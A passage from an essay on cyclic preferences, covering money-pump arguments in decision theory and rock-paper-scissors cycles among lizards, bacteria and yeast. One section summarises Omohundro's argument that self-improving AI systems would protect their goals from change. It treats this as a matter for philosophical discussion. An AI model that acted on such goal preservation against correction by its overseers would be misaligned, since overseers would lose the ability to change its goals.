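Without a restriction like Broome's, redescribing the options can always explain away a cycle, which is the problem Hanson raised. If "Billy rather than Joey" and "Billy rather than Micky" are separate options, the girl's three pairs contain six options, each of which appears in only one pair. An observer can assign 1 to every option she chooses and 0 to every option she rejects, so a utility function will fit whatever she chooses.

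An ordinary utility function for the three boys rules out only the two cycles. With more options, a ranking rules out more patterns of choice. Five options make ten pairs and 1,024 possible patterns, and Birnbaum and Gutierrez note that only 120 of these are transitive. With ten options, only about one pattern in ten million is transitive.

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that the preferences we attribute to someone should help with prediction. He also put this in terms of message length. Suppose one observer wants to tell another how a person behaves. Describing the person's preferences is useful if it shortens the whole message, including that description.

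With ten boys, for example, there are 45 pairs, so listing the girl's choices takes 45 bits, one per pair. If she has a consistent ranking, the observer can send that instead, which takes about 22 bits because there are 3,628,800 possible rankings. The redescribed utility function is no shorter than the list of 45 choices, because it is the same list in another form. The observer can use it to predict that she will choose the same way if she meets the same pair again, but can't use it to predict her choice from a new pair. If she has a consistent ranking, an observer who has seen her choose between each boy and the next one down can work out the other 36 choices from those nine.

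This standard does not always favour a utility function. If the girl compares boys by counting wins, an observer who knows how she rates each boy on kindness, looks and humour can predict all 45 choices, including any cycles. A model with a consistent ranking would need a list of exceptions. Regret theory is also a candidate, because it predicts the direction of a cycle. The prisoner's rule is another, because the jailer can apply it with a clock.

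A description of the options that predicts someone's choices well can include details that Broome's criterion would exclude. Suppose Maurice always chose whichever holiday the travel agent mentioned last. An observer who recorded the order could predict his choices perfectly, and ought to include it in the description. But the order gives Maurice no reason to prefer one holiday to another, so by Broome's criterion he could not use it to deny that his preferences were cyclic.

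## What a preference cycle costs the person who has it

A preference cycle does a person no harm until she acts on it. The money pump is the best-known argument that acting on it could lose her a lot of money. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She owns A, and will pay a cent to swap any option for one she prefers.

1. She prefers C to A, so she pays a cent to swap A for C.
2. She prefers B to C, so she pays a second cent to swap C for B.
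3. She prefers A to B, so she pays a third cent to swap B for A.

She now has A again and is three cents poorer. Her preferences have not changed, so the trader can start again.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes introduced the example in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955) and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In the example, Mr S. can be a full professor on \$5,000, an associate professor on \$5,500 or an assistant professor on \$6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by \$500, but the higher salary when they differ by \$1,000. The head of department charges him \$25 to move from assistant to associate professor, and another \$25 to become a full professor. The head then reminds Mr S. that he would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor.

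Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, doubts that Davidson and his co-authors meant to show that Mr S. pays for something he could have kept for free. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on trades, is that a choice is rational only if the chooser prefers no alternative to it, and Mr S. has no such choice among the three jobs.

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz points out that Mr S. could turn down a job when only two are available and still find it acceptable when all three are, like the guest choosing cake. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if at least one option is acceptable when all are available, and vicious if none is. The money pump works on both kinds, because each offer involves only two options.

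The pump does depend on several other assumptions:

- **She will pay for each swap.** Gustafsson thinks that any real preference must be worth some amount, however small.
- **She prefers having more money.** Otherwise she has no reason to mind losing it.
- **Her preferences stay the same.** Neither the payments nor the earlier swaps affect which option she prefers.
- **She acts on each preference separately.** She does not follow a plan that would make her turn down an option she prefers.
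- **She does not look ahead.** She treats each offer as if it were the last.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that the pump does not apply in competitions, such as the game with the three dice. A player who holds B against a rival's A would pay to swap dice, because the swap raises her chance of winning from one third to two thirds. But if the trader then offered her C and gave A to her rival, her chance would fall to five ninths, so she would refuse.

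### Looking ahead

Someone who knows less than the trader can lose money without being irrational, so the money pump is a convincing argument against cyclic preferences only if it works on a person who knows in advance what the trader will offer. She can use backward induction, working out what she would do at the last offer and reasoning back to the first.

1. At the third offer, she would have B and have paid two cents. She would pay a third cent for A, because she prefers A to B.
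2. At the second offer, she would have C and have paid one cent. If she accepted B, she would go on to accept A and end up three cents poorer. She prefers C to A, so she would refuse.
3. At the first offer, she can keep A, or pay one cent for C and stop there. She prefers C, so she accepts.

She makes one swap and pays one cent for an option she prefers. If the trader plans a fourth offer, of C for A again, she refuses the first. She would accept the fourth offer, so accepting the third would leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she would refuse the third offer and keep B. She would therefore accept B at the second offer, so accepting the first would leave her with B. She prefers A to B, so she keeps A.

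Rabinowicz used to agree with philosophers who thought that foresight protected people from the money pump. In 1997 he found a version that works on people who look ahead. The trader makes an offer at each of three stages, and if the person refuses one, the trader repeats it at the next.

At the last stage, she accepts whatever he offers, because she prefers it and no more offers will follow. At the second stage, she knows she will accept the last offer whatever she does now, so refusing would only leave her with one swap fewer at the end. One more swap always gets her an option she prefers, so she accepts. At the first stage, refusing would leave her with B after two swaps, while accepting would leave her with A after three. She prefers A to B even after paying for the extra swap, so she accepts. She ends up with A again but three cents poorer, although she foresaw everything and could have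 kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

This reasoning assumes that she would still trust herself to choose rationally after refusing an offer she should have accepted. But someone who has just made one mistake might expect to make another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this problem with their Upfront Money Pump. Suppose Mr S. is already a full professor, and the head of department has three offers for him. If he accepts one, he gets no more offers.

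1. He can pay \$25 to remain a full professor.
2. He can become an associate professor.
3. He can become an assistant professor.

Mr S. would accept the third offer, because he prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor. So at the second offer he would really be choosing between associate and assistant professor, and would choose associate. At the first, he is really choosing between being an associate professor and being a full professor who is \$25 poorer. He prefers being a full professor, even with \$25 less, so he pays \$25 to keep a job he already has. Each choice this reasoning recommends would end the trading, so he never has to rely on his own rationality after a mistake.

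A short-sighted Mr S. would see no point in paying for his own job. He would turn down the associate professorship and become an assistant professor for free. The Upfront Money Pump therefore works only on people who look ahead, while Rabinowicz's persistent trader can exploit short-sighted people too.

### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Ned McClennen thinks that a person should choose a plan with an acceptable outcome and stick to it, rather than act on each preference separately. He calls this being resolute. A resolute Mr S. could decide to refuse all three offers and remain a full professor for free. He would refuse the third offer even though, without the plan, he would rather be an assistant professor. Resoluteness can't help him if his cycle is vicious, because then no plan has an acceptable outcome.

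Gustafsson replies that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. He considers several ways in which Mr S. might manage to stick to his plan:

- He might refuse the third offer although he still prefers, all things considered, to accept it. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational.
- The plan might change his preferences. But then he has escaped the pump by giving up his cycle, so he can't use his escape to defend it.
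- The plan might make him unable to accept. But then he is no longer in the situation that Gustafsson described, in which he can accept every offer.
- He might care about keeping to his plans. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, because Mr S.'s reasons for making the plan no longer apply once he reaches the third offer.

The second reply is strong, and it fits McClennen's own view that making a plan changes how a person evaluates later options. The last reply is more doubtful, because many people value being able to rely on their own resolutions, and this is not obviously irrational.

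Rabinowicz accepts that resolute people can avoid exploitation when their cycles are benign, but he denies that rationality requires them to be resolute or that being open to exploitation shows that someone is irrational. He compares a person at different times to a married couple with shared property. Suppose a wife prefers a red sofa to a blue one and a blue sofa to a green one, while her husband prefers green to red. They own a blue sofa. A trader can charge the wife to swap blue for red, the husband to swap red for green, and the wife to swap green for blue. The couple have lost money, although neither has cyclic preferences and each made sensible swaps.

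The comparison is imperfect because the husband and wife want different things, but a person with a cycle has the same preferences at every offer. Gustafsson makes this objection to a similar defence of cycles, and argues that someone whose preferences stay the same should be able to coordinate with her later self.

Rabinowicz has another example, in which a person fears that her judgement will get worse. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she will be too gloomy tomorrow, and will then give a horse a 50 per cent chance of winning. She now thinks that, if this happens, the horse's real chance will be 75 per cent. A bookmaker offers her three deals:

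1. She pays £1 for a bet that returns £5 if she is gloomy tomorrow.
2. She pays £15 for a bet that returns £20 if the horse wins, with a full refund if she is not gloomy.
3. If she is gloomy, the bookmaker buys back the second bet for £10.

Each deal is fair by her own estimates when she makes it. If she is not gloomy, she loses £1 on the first bet and gets a refund on the second. If she is gloomy, she gains £4 on the first and loses £5 on the second. So she loses £1 either way, although she may have good reason to distrust her future judgement.

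This example shows that a person can be open to exploitation without being irrational. But, as Rabinowicz acknowledges, someone with cyclic preferences need not expect her judgement to get worse, so the example does not establish that she is rational. It does mean that we have to consider her reasons for her preferences as well as how a trader could exploit them.

She may have good reasons for each preference. Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, describes an example by the philosopher Johanna Thoma.

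| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 m² | garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | brick wall | 30 minutes |

Thoma prefers B to A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. Rabinowicz thinks that if a cycle can have good reasons like these behind it, the threat of exploitation may not be enough to make it irrational.

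### Pumping people in experiments

Researchers have used money pumps on people with preference reversals. If a woman chooses lottery B over lottery A but values A at £6 and B at £4, an experimenter can sell her A for £6, let her swap it for B, and buy B back for £4. She is then £2 poorer and has no lottery, so the experimenter can repeat the trades.

*The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) found that reversals became less common in those settings. Gustafsson also cites a 2016 article by Arkes and colleagues, which found that people do not let themselves be pumped continuously. He thinks this fits his argument, because people who change their preferences to avoid being pumped have learned the argument's lesson.

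But people can stop losing money without becoming consistent. The woman who loses £2 might change her mind about the lotteries, name more careful prices, or refuse to trade. The money-pump experiments are weaker evidence about cycles that consist only of choices, such as those Tversky found among gambles, because they rely on the prices people name. The 1991 regret experiment was designed to avoid using such prices.

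A better experiment would start with people who repeatedly make the same cyclic choices. Researchers could run a money pump on them, then ask about the same pairs again with no trader involved. If the cycles returned, the participants would have learned to distrust traders without making their preferences consistent.

### Waste without a trader

A preference cycle can be wasteful even if nobody is trying to exploit it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If he always drives to the city he prefers, he will go round in circles, wasting time and energy. A tenant with the preferences Thoma describes, who moved whenever she preferred another flat, would keep paying for a removal van.

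The loss can be much larger than a few cents. Edward describes a case by the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a patient wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings, so each day he accepts £10,000 to move up one. When he reaches 1,000, he has £10 million, but he would rather be at 0 without the money. No one has deceived him, and he could have avoided the outcome by deciding in advance where to stop.

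Someone with a cycle can also lose control over what she ends up with. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that if she compares options in pairs and eliminates the loser each time, whoever sets the order can decide the result. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a salesman who wants to sell her B only has to ask her to compare A with C first. She will choose C, and then choose B over C.

### Whether the loss is a reason to become consistent

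*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that AI systems which pursue goals and can improve themselves will come to represent those goals as utility functions. In his talk on the paper, Omohundro says that competition in markets and in nature creates pressure to fix only the weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting. He argues that a self-improving system would look for every weakness that anyone could exploit, and fix those it could without using too many resources.

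But a system could avoid many losses without becoming consistent, by never accepting an option if it has already given up one it prefers. In the first money pump, it would swap A for C but then refuse B, because it has already given up A, which it prefers to B. It would have paid one cent for an option it prefers to A. This rule also works against Rabinowicz's persistent trader, and the system only needs to remember its past swaps.

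The best defence of Omohundro is that other pumps can exploit a system that follows the rule. In one that Gustafsson describes, the system has an equal chance of receiving A, B or C. A trader will wait for the result and then offer, for two cents, to swap A for C, B for A, or C for B. The system would accept in each case, so it would still have an equal chance of ending up with A, B or C, but would be two cents poorer. If it foresaw this, it would pay the trader one cent beforehand to go away. A system that wanted to remove every such weakness might find it easier to make its preferences consistent than to keep adding rules.

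Omohundro's own account of self-improvement raises another difficulty for his argument. He thinks that self-improving systems will protect their goals from change, because a future version with different goals would act against the present ones. But a system with a cycle can become consistent only by giving up a preference it now has. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing the first preference makes B its favourite, reversing the second makes C its favourite, and reversing the third makes A its favourite. The threat of losing money gives the system a reason to reverse one of these preferences, but does not determine which one.

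Someone with a cycle might also ask why she should count the three cents as a loss, since she thought each swap was worth a cent when she made it. Even if she does count it as a loss, she might accept it because she paid it for three improvements, and see no reason to change her preferences.

The best reply is that when she directly compares where she started with where she ended up, she prefers A to A with three cents less. To claim that the three improvements make up for the three cents, she would have to infer that a series of improvements leaves her better off overall. That inference relies on transitivity, and her preferences are not transitive. The online discussion *A confusion about preference orderings* similarly argues that, if the assumptions of the money pump hold, she ends up with something she likes less than what she would have had without trading.

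Her question is harder to answer for the gamble. Whichever option she receives, the trader replaces it with one she prefers, even after paying two cents, so she could say that the trade improves every possible result. Gustafsson instead compares her overall chances, which are the same as before except that she is certain to be two cents poorer. Both ways of comparing gambles seem reasonable, but they give opposite answers here. Gustafsson notes that nobody who accepts both can have the cycle, so she must give up one of them or change her preferences.

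How much a person loses through a cycle depends on the choices they are likely to face. A tenant who expects to move only once has little to lose from a cycle among three flats. To remove it, she would have to decide how much space is worth a longer commute, which may be hard. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that removing a cycle can sometimes be worse for a person than keeping it, and this may be true for her.

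Gustafsson's argument would still apply to her, because he is not claiming that cycles have bad effects. He assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation. Otherwise, he argues, whether a person is rational would depend on whether she happened to meet a trader. Someone who rejects this assumption can agree that the tenant would be foolish to keep moving from flat to flat, but deny that she is irrational while she stays where she is.

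## Genetic types that beat one another in a circle

Genetic types have no preferences, so when Yudkowsky wrote that allele A might beat allele B, he meant that A might become more common when the two compete. Biologists can test whether one type beats another by mixing the two in known proportions, letting them reproduce and counting them again. The result holds only for the conditions of the test, such as the food supply and whether the organisms can move around.

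It can also depend on the starting proportions. Park, Pichugin and Traulsen (2020), in *Why is cyclic dominance so rare?*, distinguish three relationships between a pair of types:

- **Dominance.** One type increases whether it starts out rare or common, until the other has gone.
- **Coexistence.** Each type increases when it is rare, so both survive.
- **Bistability.** Each type increases when it is common, so whichever starts with a large enough share takes over.

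In the first case, one type beats the other regardless of how common each is. In the other two, a type's fitness depends on how common it and its competitors are, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

Cycles require a type's growth rate to depend on which types it is competing with. If every type multiplied at a fixed rate, the faster of any two would always win. The rates would then rank the types in a single order, as a utility function ranks options, which would rule out cycles.

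### The arithmetic of rock-paper-scissors

Suppose that type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of a large population and multiplies at a rate $f_i$, which is its fitness. The population as a whole multiplies at the average rate $\bar{f}$, with each type counted in proportion to its share. Type $i$'s share then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}), \qquad \bar{f} = \sum_j x_j f_j.$$

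This is the replicator equation. A type's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. The equation assumes that offspring belong to the same type as their parents.

Now suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in the children's game of rock-paper-scissors. Individuals meet at random. Each win adds 1 to a type's fitness, each loss subtracts 1, and meeting one's own type makes no difference. If the shares are $a$, $b$ and $c$, then

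$$f_A = b - c, \qquad f_B = c - a, \qquad f_C = a - b.$$

The average is $a(b-c) + b(c-a) + c(a-b)$, which is always zero, because every win for one type is a loss for another.

If A starts with 50 per cent of the population, B with 30 and C with 20, their fitnesses are:

- A: 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1
- B: 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3
- C: 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2

C grows fastest because A, the type it beats, is the most common. As C spreads, A declines and B has more opponents it can beat. B then spreads, which helps A, the type that beats B. The most common type changes from A to C, then to B, then back to A, while average fitness stays at zero.

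The product of the three shares shows how wide the swings are. It is largest, at 1/27, when the shares are equal, and close to zero when any type has almost disappeared. Its growth rate is the sum of the three fitnesses minus three times the average fitness. In this game that difference is zero, so the product stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, and each type's share keeps moving between about 18 and 52 per cent.

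This balance is delicate. If a win is worth $w$ and a loss costs $l$, the growth rate of the product becomes

$$(w - l)\,\big[1 - 3(ab + bc + ca)\big].$$

The expression in square brackets is zero when the shares are equal and positive otherwise, so the result depends on whether wins or losses are larger:

- If wins are larger, the product rises, the circulation dies down and the shares approach a third each.
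- If losses are larger, the product falls and the swings get wider. Each type in turn comes close to taking over and then close to dying out.

Real populations are finite, so widening swings end with the loss of a type. If B dies out first, no remaining type beats C, and C eliminates A. The surviving type is therefore the one that the first type to die out used to beat.

The swings also widen if the population reproduces in separate generations, even when wins and losses are equal. Suppose each individual leaves one offspring on average, plus or minus its payoff. Starting from the same shares as before, A's share is multiplied by 1.1, B's by 0.7 and C's by 1.2, so the product of the shares is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.7 × 1.2, or about 0.92. The product keeps falling because three positive numbers that average 1 have a product below 1 unless they are all equal.

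In all these versions, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so knowing which type wins each pair is not enough to predict whether the three will cycle, settle down or drive one another extinct. Schreiber and Killingback (2013) list rock-paper-scissors among the games biologists have found useful, in this case for studying populations that constantly cycle between strategies.

### Three kinds of male lizard

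The best-known example in animals is the side-blotched lizard of western North America. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different way of getting mates.

- Orange males are aggressive and guard several females. They do better than blue males, who guard only one.
- Blue males watch their mates closely, so they do better than yellow males.
- Yellow males sneak matings with females that other males are guarding. They do better than orange males, who have too many females to watch.

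Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, tried to explain why all three kinds persist. They reasoned that one strategy should prevail unless the kinds have exactly equal fitness or each has an advantage when it is rare. They estimated the payoffs from field data and used them in a model of the game. According to *Multi-strategy evolutionary games*, they studied how common each colour was from 1990 to 1995, and their model predicted that the frequencies would oscillate. Lively told The New York Times (2026) that Sinervo jumped up and shouted "It's rock-paper-scissors!" while the two men were puzzling over the data in a coffee shop.

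Six years is a short time to establish a cycle from, and the earlier work had concentrated on how many offspring males fathered, which is only one part of fitness. *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* used a continuous record of one natural population from 1990 to 2013 and data from three experimental populations. It took a broader view of fitness and confirmed the same basic cycle.

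The evidence is still less direct than a laboratory competition between two types, because researchers have to estimate how each colour affects the others while all three live together and the weather and food supply change from year to year. But the cycle reappeared in a longer record and under a different measure of fitness, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the first six years.

The replicator equation also requires sons to resemble their fathers. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) report identifying the genetic basis of the three colours.

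Sinervo later found a second lizard species with the same cycle of mating strategies, according to UC Santa Cruz. Orange males again win by force and yellow males by deception, but the males that guard their mates and cooperate against the yellows have white bellies. The resemblance surprised him. Either the cycle had evolved twice or both species had inherited it from a common ancestor, in which case it would be very old.

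### Bacteria on a plate and in a flask

Bacteria allow a more direct test, because researchers can compete any two strains by themselves. Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make a toxin called a colicin, which kills other strains of the same species. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, describes the cycle:

1. Toxin producers kill sensitive bacteria.
2. Resistant bacteria outgrow producers, because making the toxin is costly.
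3. Sensitive bacteria outgrow resistant ones, because resistance is costly too.

Resistance has a drawback because the toxin enters a cell through proteins that also take up nutrients. A mutation that alters these proteins keeps the toxin out but makes feeding harder.

In 2002, biologists tested whether three such strains could live together. They first measured how pairs of strains grew over 24 hours. In liquid, the resistant strain went through 1.91 times as many doublings as the producer, but 0.59 times as many as the sensitive strain. On plates, the figures were 1.90 and 0.73. They did not measure the producer against the sensitive strain this way, but they saw that the toxin killed sensitive cells effectively.

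They then put all three strains together in three environments. The first was a shaken flask of liquid. The second was a plate of solid food, where the bacteria stayed roughly in place. Every day, the researchers pressed the plate onto velvet and then pressed a fresh plate onto the same velvet, so the new colonies kept the old pattern. The third was also a plate, but they pressed it onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

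All three strains were still abundant on the undisturbed plates after a week, or about 66 generations. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, the sensitive strain and the producer both became too rare to detect, and only the resistant strain remained. The scrambled plates gave the same result as the flasks, so the difference cannot be due to growing in liquid.

A computer simulation showed why. When the strains mixed freely, the producer quickly killed off the sensitive strain, the only one that could outgrow the resistant strain. The resistant strain then displaced the producer. As in the rock-paper-scissors calculation, the first type to die out was the one that could have beaten the survivor. On the undisturbed plates, the strains met only at the edges of their patches, so no strain could reach all the bacteria it could beat at once. A patch of producers could spread into its sensitive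 neighbours while resistant bacteria were invading it from the other side.

Photographs of the plates showed resistant patches advancing on producers, and producers advancing on sensitive patches. Sensitive and resistant patches looked too similar for anyone to see whether the sensitive strain was advancing on the resistant one, but the sensitive strain did not steadily decline, which suggests that it was gaining ground somewhere. The researchers stopped after a week because sensitive bacteria had begun to produce resistant mutants, so the experiment does not show how long the three strains could have lasted.

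Whether producers beat sensitive bacteria also depends on mixing and on how many producers there are at the start. According to *Spatial structure*, producers rarely thrive in a well-mixed environment when they are scarce. Making the toxin burdens them, but any bacteria nearby can use the food and space that it frees. On a plate, the toxin stays close to the producers, so they get most of the benefit.

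*Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions among strains* describes three strains of *E. coli* engineered to form a cycle that does not depend on resistance slowing growth. Each strain makes a different toxin. It is immune to its own toxin and to the toxin of the strain it is meant to beat, so it can kill that strain without being killed in return.

### Yeast that lost to their ancestors

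The lizards and the bacteria compete with types that are alive at the same time. A different kind of cycle could arise over time in a single line of descent. Suppose type B replaces type A, and type C later replaces B. If someone had kept a sample of A, it might beat C.

In 1983, Charlotte Paquin and Julian Adams reported a result of this kind in yeast. They grew yeast in vessels with a continuous but limited supply of glucose, and took each sudden change in the frequency of a neutral genetic marker as a sign that a better-adapted type had spread. According to *Hunger Artists*, a later paper on yeast grown in such conditions, fitness was not transitive in some of Paquin and Adams's populations, so a type could beat the one before it and still lose to an earlier one.

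Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, doubt that these types replaced one another. Paquin and Adams counted four replacements in 245 generations in yeast with one set of chromosomes, and six in 305 in yeast with two. But the strongest known beneficial mutations in these conditions give an advantage of about 30 per cent and would need at least 150 generations to take over a population of four billion cells, so four complete replacements, one after another, would take at least 600 generations.

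Buskirk and colleagues therefore think that Paquin and Adams were comparing lineages that lived side by side. That would explain the sudden changes in the marker's frequency, since a lineage can cause them by becoming common without taking over. It would also mean that the 1983 result, which biologists have cited as the first cycle along a line of descent, is a cycle among competitors, like those in the lizards and the bacteria.

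Buskirk and colleagues found a better example in their own experiment. They had grown about 600 populations of yeast for 1,000 generations and frozen samples along the way. In one population, they were surprised to find that yeast from the end of the experiment lost to their ancestor. They revived samples from three dates, each after one genetic type had finished replacing another, and competed them in pairs.

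| Sample | Generation | Makes a toxin | Immune to the toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0 | yes | yes |
| Intermediate | 335 | no | yes |
| Late | 1,000 | no | no |

The intermediate yeast were 3.8 per cent fitter than the early yeast, and the late yeast were 1.2 per cent fitter than the intermediate yeast. But the late yeast often lost to the early yeast. If the advantages had added up, the late yeast would have been about 5 per cent fitter.

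The toxin comes from a virus that lives inside yeast cells, passes from parent to offspring, and protects its host from the toxin. During the experiment, the yeast acquired useful mutations in their own genes, while their viruses first stopped making the toxin and then stopped protecting against it. Losing the protection did no harm at that point, because no yeast in the population made the toxin any more. But it left the late yeast vulnerable to the ancestor's toxin when the researchers reintroduced the ancestor.

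To test this explanation, the researchers removed the virus from the early yeast. The late yeast were then 4.3 per cent fitter than the early yeast, whatever the starting proportions, so the virus was necessary for the cycle.

They also investigated why the virus had deteriorated. Mutant viruses made no measurable difference to the growth of their hosts when no toxin was involved, so selection among yeast cells could not easily explain the deterioration. The researchers created yeast cells that contained both the original virus and a mutant one, and grew six lines of them. They restarted each line from a single cell seven times, which left little opportunity for yeast cells to compete. All six lines still lost the ability to kill, because the mutant viruses were outcompeting the original ones inside the cells.

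Selection thus favoured both yeast with better genes and, within each cell, viruses that multiplied faster. The selection among viruses happened to disarm the yeast. Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, describe the experiments as confirming that natural selection can sometimes reduce fitness. This is right if fitness means success against the ancestor. But the late yeast were clearly fitter than an ancestor without the virus, so whether fitness rose or fell depends on the competitor.

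### Circulation and succession

In the last link of the yeast cycle, the ancestor's toxin lets it beat the late yeast only if it starts with a large enough share of the mixture. With a smaller share, it makes too little toxin to stop them. This dependence on starting shares is called bistability. A few ancestral cells that got into a population of late yeast would probably die out, so the population could not return to its starting point in this way. Researchers completed the cycle only by taking the ancestor out of a freezer and mixing in enough of it.

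The lizards need no such help, because all three colours are present in the population and a rare colour can become common again. On the undisturbed plates, the same patch can likewise pass from sensitive bacteria to producers, then to resistant bacteria, and back to sensitive ones.

Yudkowsky's example requires this kind of circulation, because a system that "churns through its cycles" keeps returning to states it has left. The lizards fit best, and the bacteria on the undisturbed plates fit fairly well. The bacterial types do not strictly differ by competing alleles, because the producer carries its toxin gene on a separate ring of DNA, while resistance comes from mutations in other genes.

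The yeast do not fit this pattern, because their population never returned to an earlier type. They raise a different difficulty for the idea that selection optimises. Each new type was an improvement on the one it replaced, but not necessarily on the ancestor. The same is true of the swaps in a money pump.

### How common the cycles are

*Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* describes cyclic dominance as apparently rare in animals, more common in plants and widespread among microbes. It gives a good reason to expect cycles in bacteria: strains make many different toxins, and cycles tend to arise when each strain is sensitive to the toxins of some competitors but not others.

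Experiments that compete many types in pairs, without choosing types because they form cycles, find very few cycles. Park and colleagues cite a study of 20 bacterial strains from a single grain of soil, in which only 3 of almost 1,000 sets of three formed a cycle. They also report that cycles are rare in plants, although the published examples suggest otherwise. In *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026) report that between 0 and 0.3 per cent of sets of three form cycles in several laboratory communities of microbes. If the winner of each pair were random, about a quarter of the sets would form cycles.

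*Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness* also found a consistent ranking with no cycles among strains of rhizobia, bacteria that live in the roots of plants such as peas and beans. Some pairs occasionally gave the opposite result when the researchers repeated the test, so testing each pair only once might have produced a false cycle, just as asking people to choose only once between each pair of options can.

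Cycles can help competitors live together, as the lizards and bacteria show, but Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi show that coexistence does not reliably indicate a cycle. In some stable communities of microbes, 60 to 70 per cent of pairs cannot coexist by themselves, yet cycles are almost absent. In the researchers' models, species can survive strong competitors without a cycle because other species keep those competitors in check.

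Park and colleagues used a simulation to study why cycles are rare. New types arose by mutation and inherited their parents' payoffs against every competitor, with small random changes. Among sets of three types in which every pair had a clear winner, only about 3.3 per cent formed a cycle. Cycles lasted about as long as consistent rankings, roughly five new mutations on average, so they were rare because they seldom formed.

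Park and colleagues conclude that cycles are more likely to form when unrelated types come together than when similar types evolve from one another. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then any two of the three have opposite results against the third. For example, B beats C but A loses to C. A new mutant usually has much the same results as its parent, so the two are unlikely to belong to the same cycle.

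This makes cycles among newly arisen alleles less likely than the figures for soil bacteria alone suggest, because those bacteria were not all close relatives. But the simulation changes payoffs in small steps, and a single mutation can sometimes have a large effect. For example, a mutation that makes a bacterium resistant to a toxin immediately lets it beat the toxin's producer, which it used to lose to.

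Researchers also sometimes use "non-transitive" for something much weaker than a cycle. Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, studied five mutations that had helped *E. coli* in a long-running evolution experiment. They grew strains with one or two of the mutations in competition at four starting proportions, from about 1 to 99 per cent. In about 80 per cent of pairs, the size of a strain's advantage depended on how common it was. The advantage usually shrank as the strain spread, partly because a fast-growing majority uses up the glucose sooner, which leaves less time for differences to build up.

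The same researchers report that several sets of three strains violated transitivity, by which they mean that the advantages did not add up. If strain X has an advantage of 10 per cent over Z, and Y has one of 4 per cent over Z, then X should have an advantage of 6 per cent over Y. An advantage of 3 per cent would count as a violation, but X would still beat Y and Y would still beat Z. For a cycle, Z would also have to beat X. Frequency-dependent selection can therefore be very common even if cycles are rare.

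Nobody has a comparable estimate for cycles along a line of descent, because few experiments pit yeast or bacteria against their distant ancestors. Buskirk and colleagues knew of no convincing case other than their own, but they found that the conditions for such a cycle arise repeatedly. Of the 142 populations they tested, about half had lost some or all of their ability to kill by generation 1,000, and about 10 per cent had lost both the toxin and the immunity to it. Those 10 per cent would be vulnerable to the ancestor's toxin, but whether they would lose to the ancestor also depends on how much their own genes had improved.

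## Whether natural selection maximises any quantity

Most genetic types do not beat one another in a circle, so natural selection might still maximise something in the ordinary case. The obvious candidate is mean fitness, the average number of offspring in the population. Mean fitness does rise if organisms reproduce asexually and each type's fitness stays fixed. Let type $i$ have a share $p_i$ and a fitness $w_i$, so that the mean is $\bar{w} = \sum_i p_i w_i$. After one generation the type's share is $p_i w_i / \bar{w}$, and the mean has changed by

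$$\Delta\bar{w} = \frac{\sum_i p_i w_i^2}{\bar{w}} - \bar{w} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Suppose half the population has a fitness of 1.0 and half has 1.2. The mean is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so in the next generation the mean rises by 0.01/1.1, to about 1.109. A variance cannot be negative, so the mean never falls. It stops rising only when everyone left has the same fitness, which here is 1.2. Fixed fitnesses rank the types in a single order, and selection moves the population up that order.

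In a sexually reproducing population, mean fitness still rises to a peak if the types differ in a single gene, mate at random and have fixed fitnesses that differ only because of survival, according to the philosopher Jonathan Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016). If any of these assumptions fails, the result no longer holds in general.

### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", that the rate of increase in a population's fitness equals its genetic variance in fitness. He considered it biology's counterpart to the second law of thermodynamics.

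Fisher used "genetic variance" to mean only the part that comes from the average effects of genes, called the additive genetic variance. The average effect of a gene variant is roughly the change in fitness from giving a random individual one more copy of it. Suppose individuals carry two copies of a gene, and those with one A and one B have a fitness of 1.0, while those with two As or two Bs have 0.8. If A and B are equally common, an extra A helps individuals with two Bs as much as it harms those who already have one A. The average effects are therefore zero, and so is the additive genetic variance. Selection leaves A and B equally common even though individuals differ in fitness.

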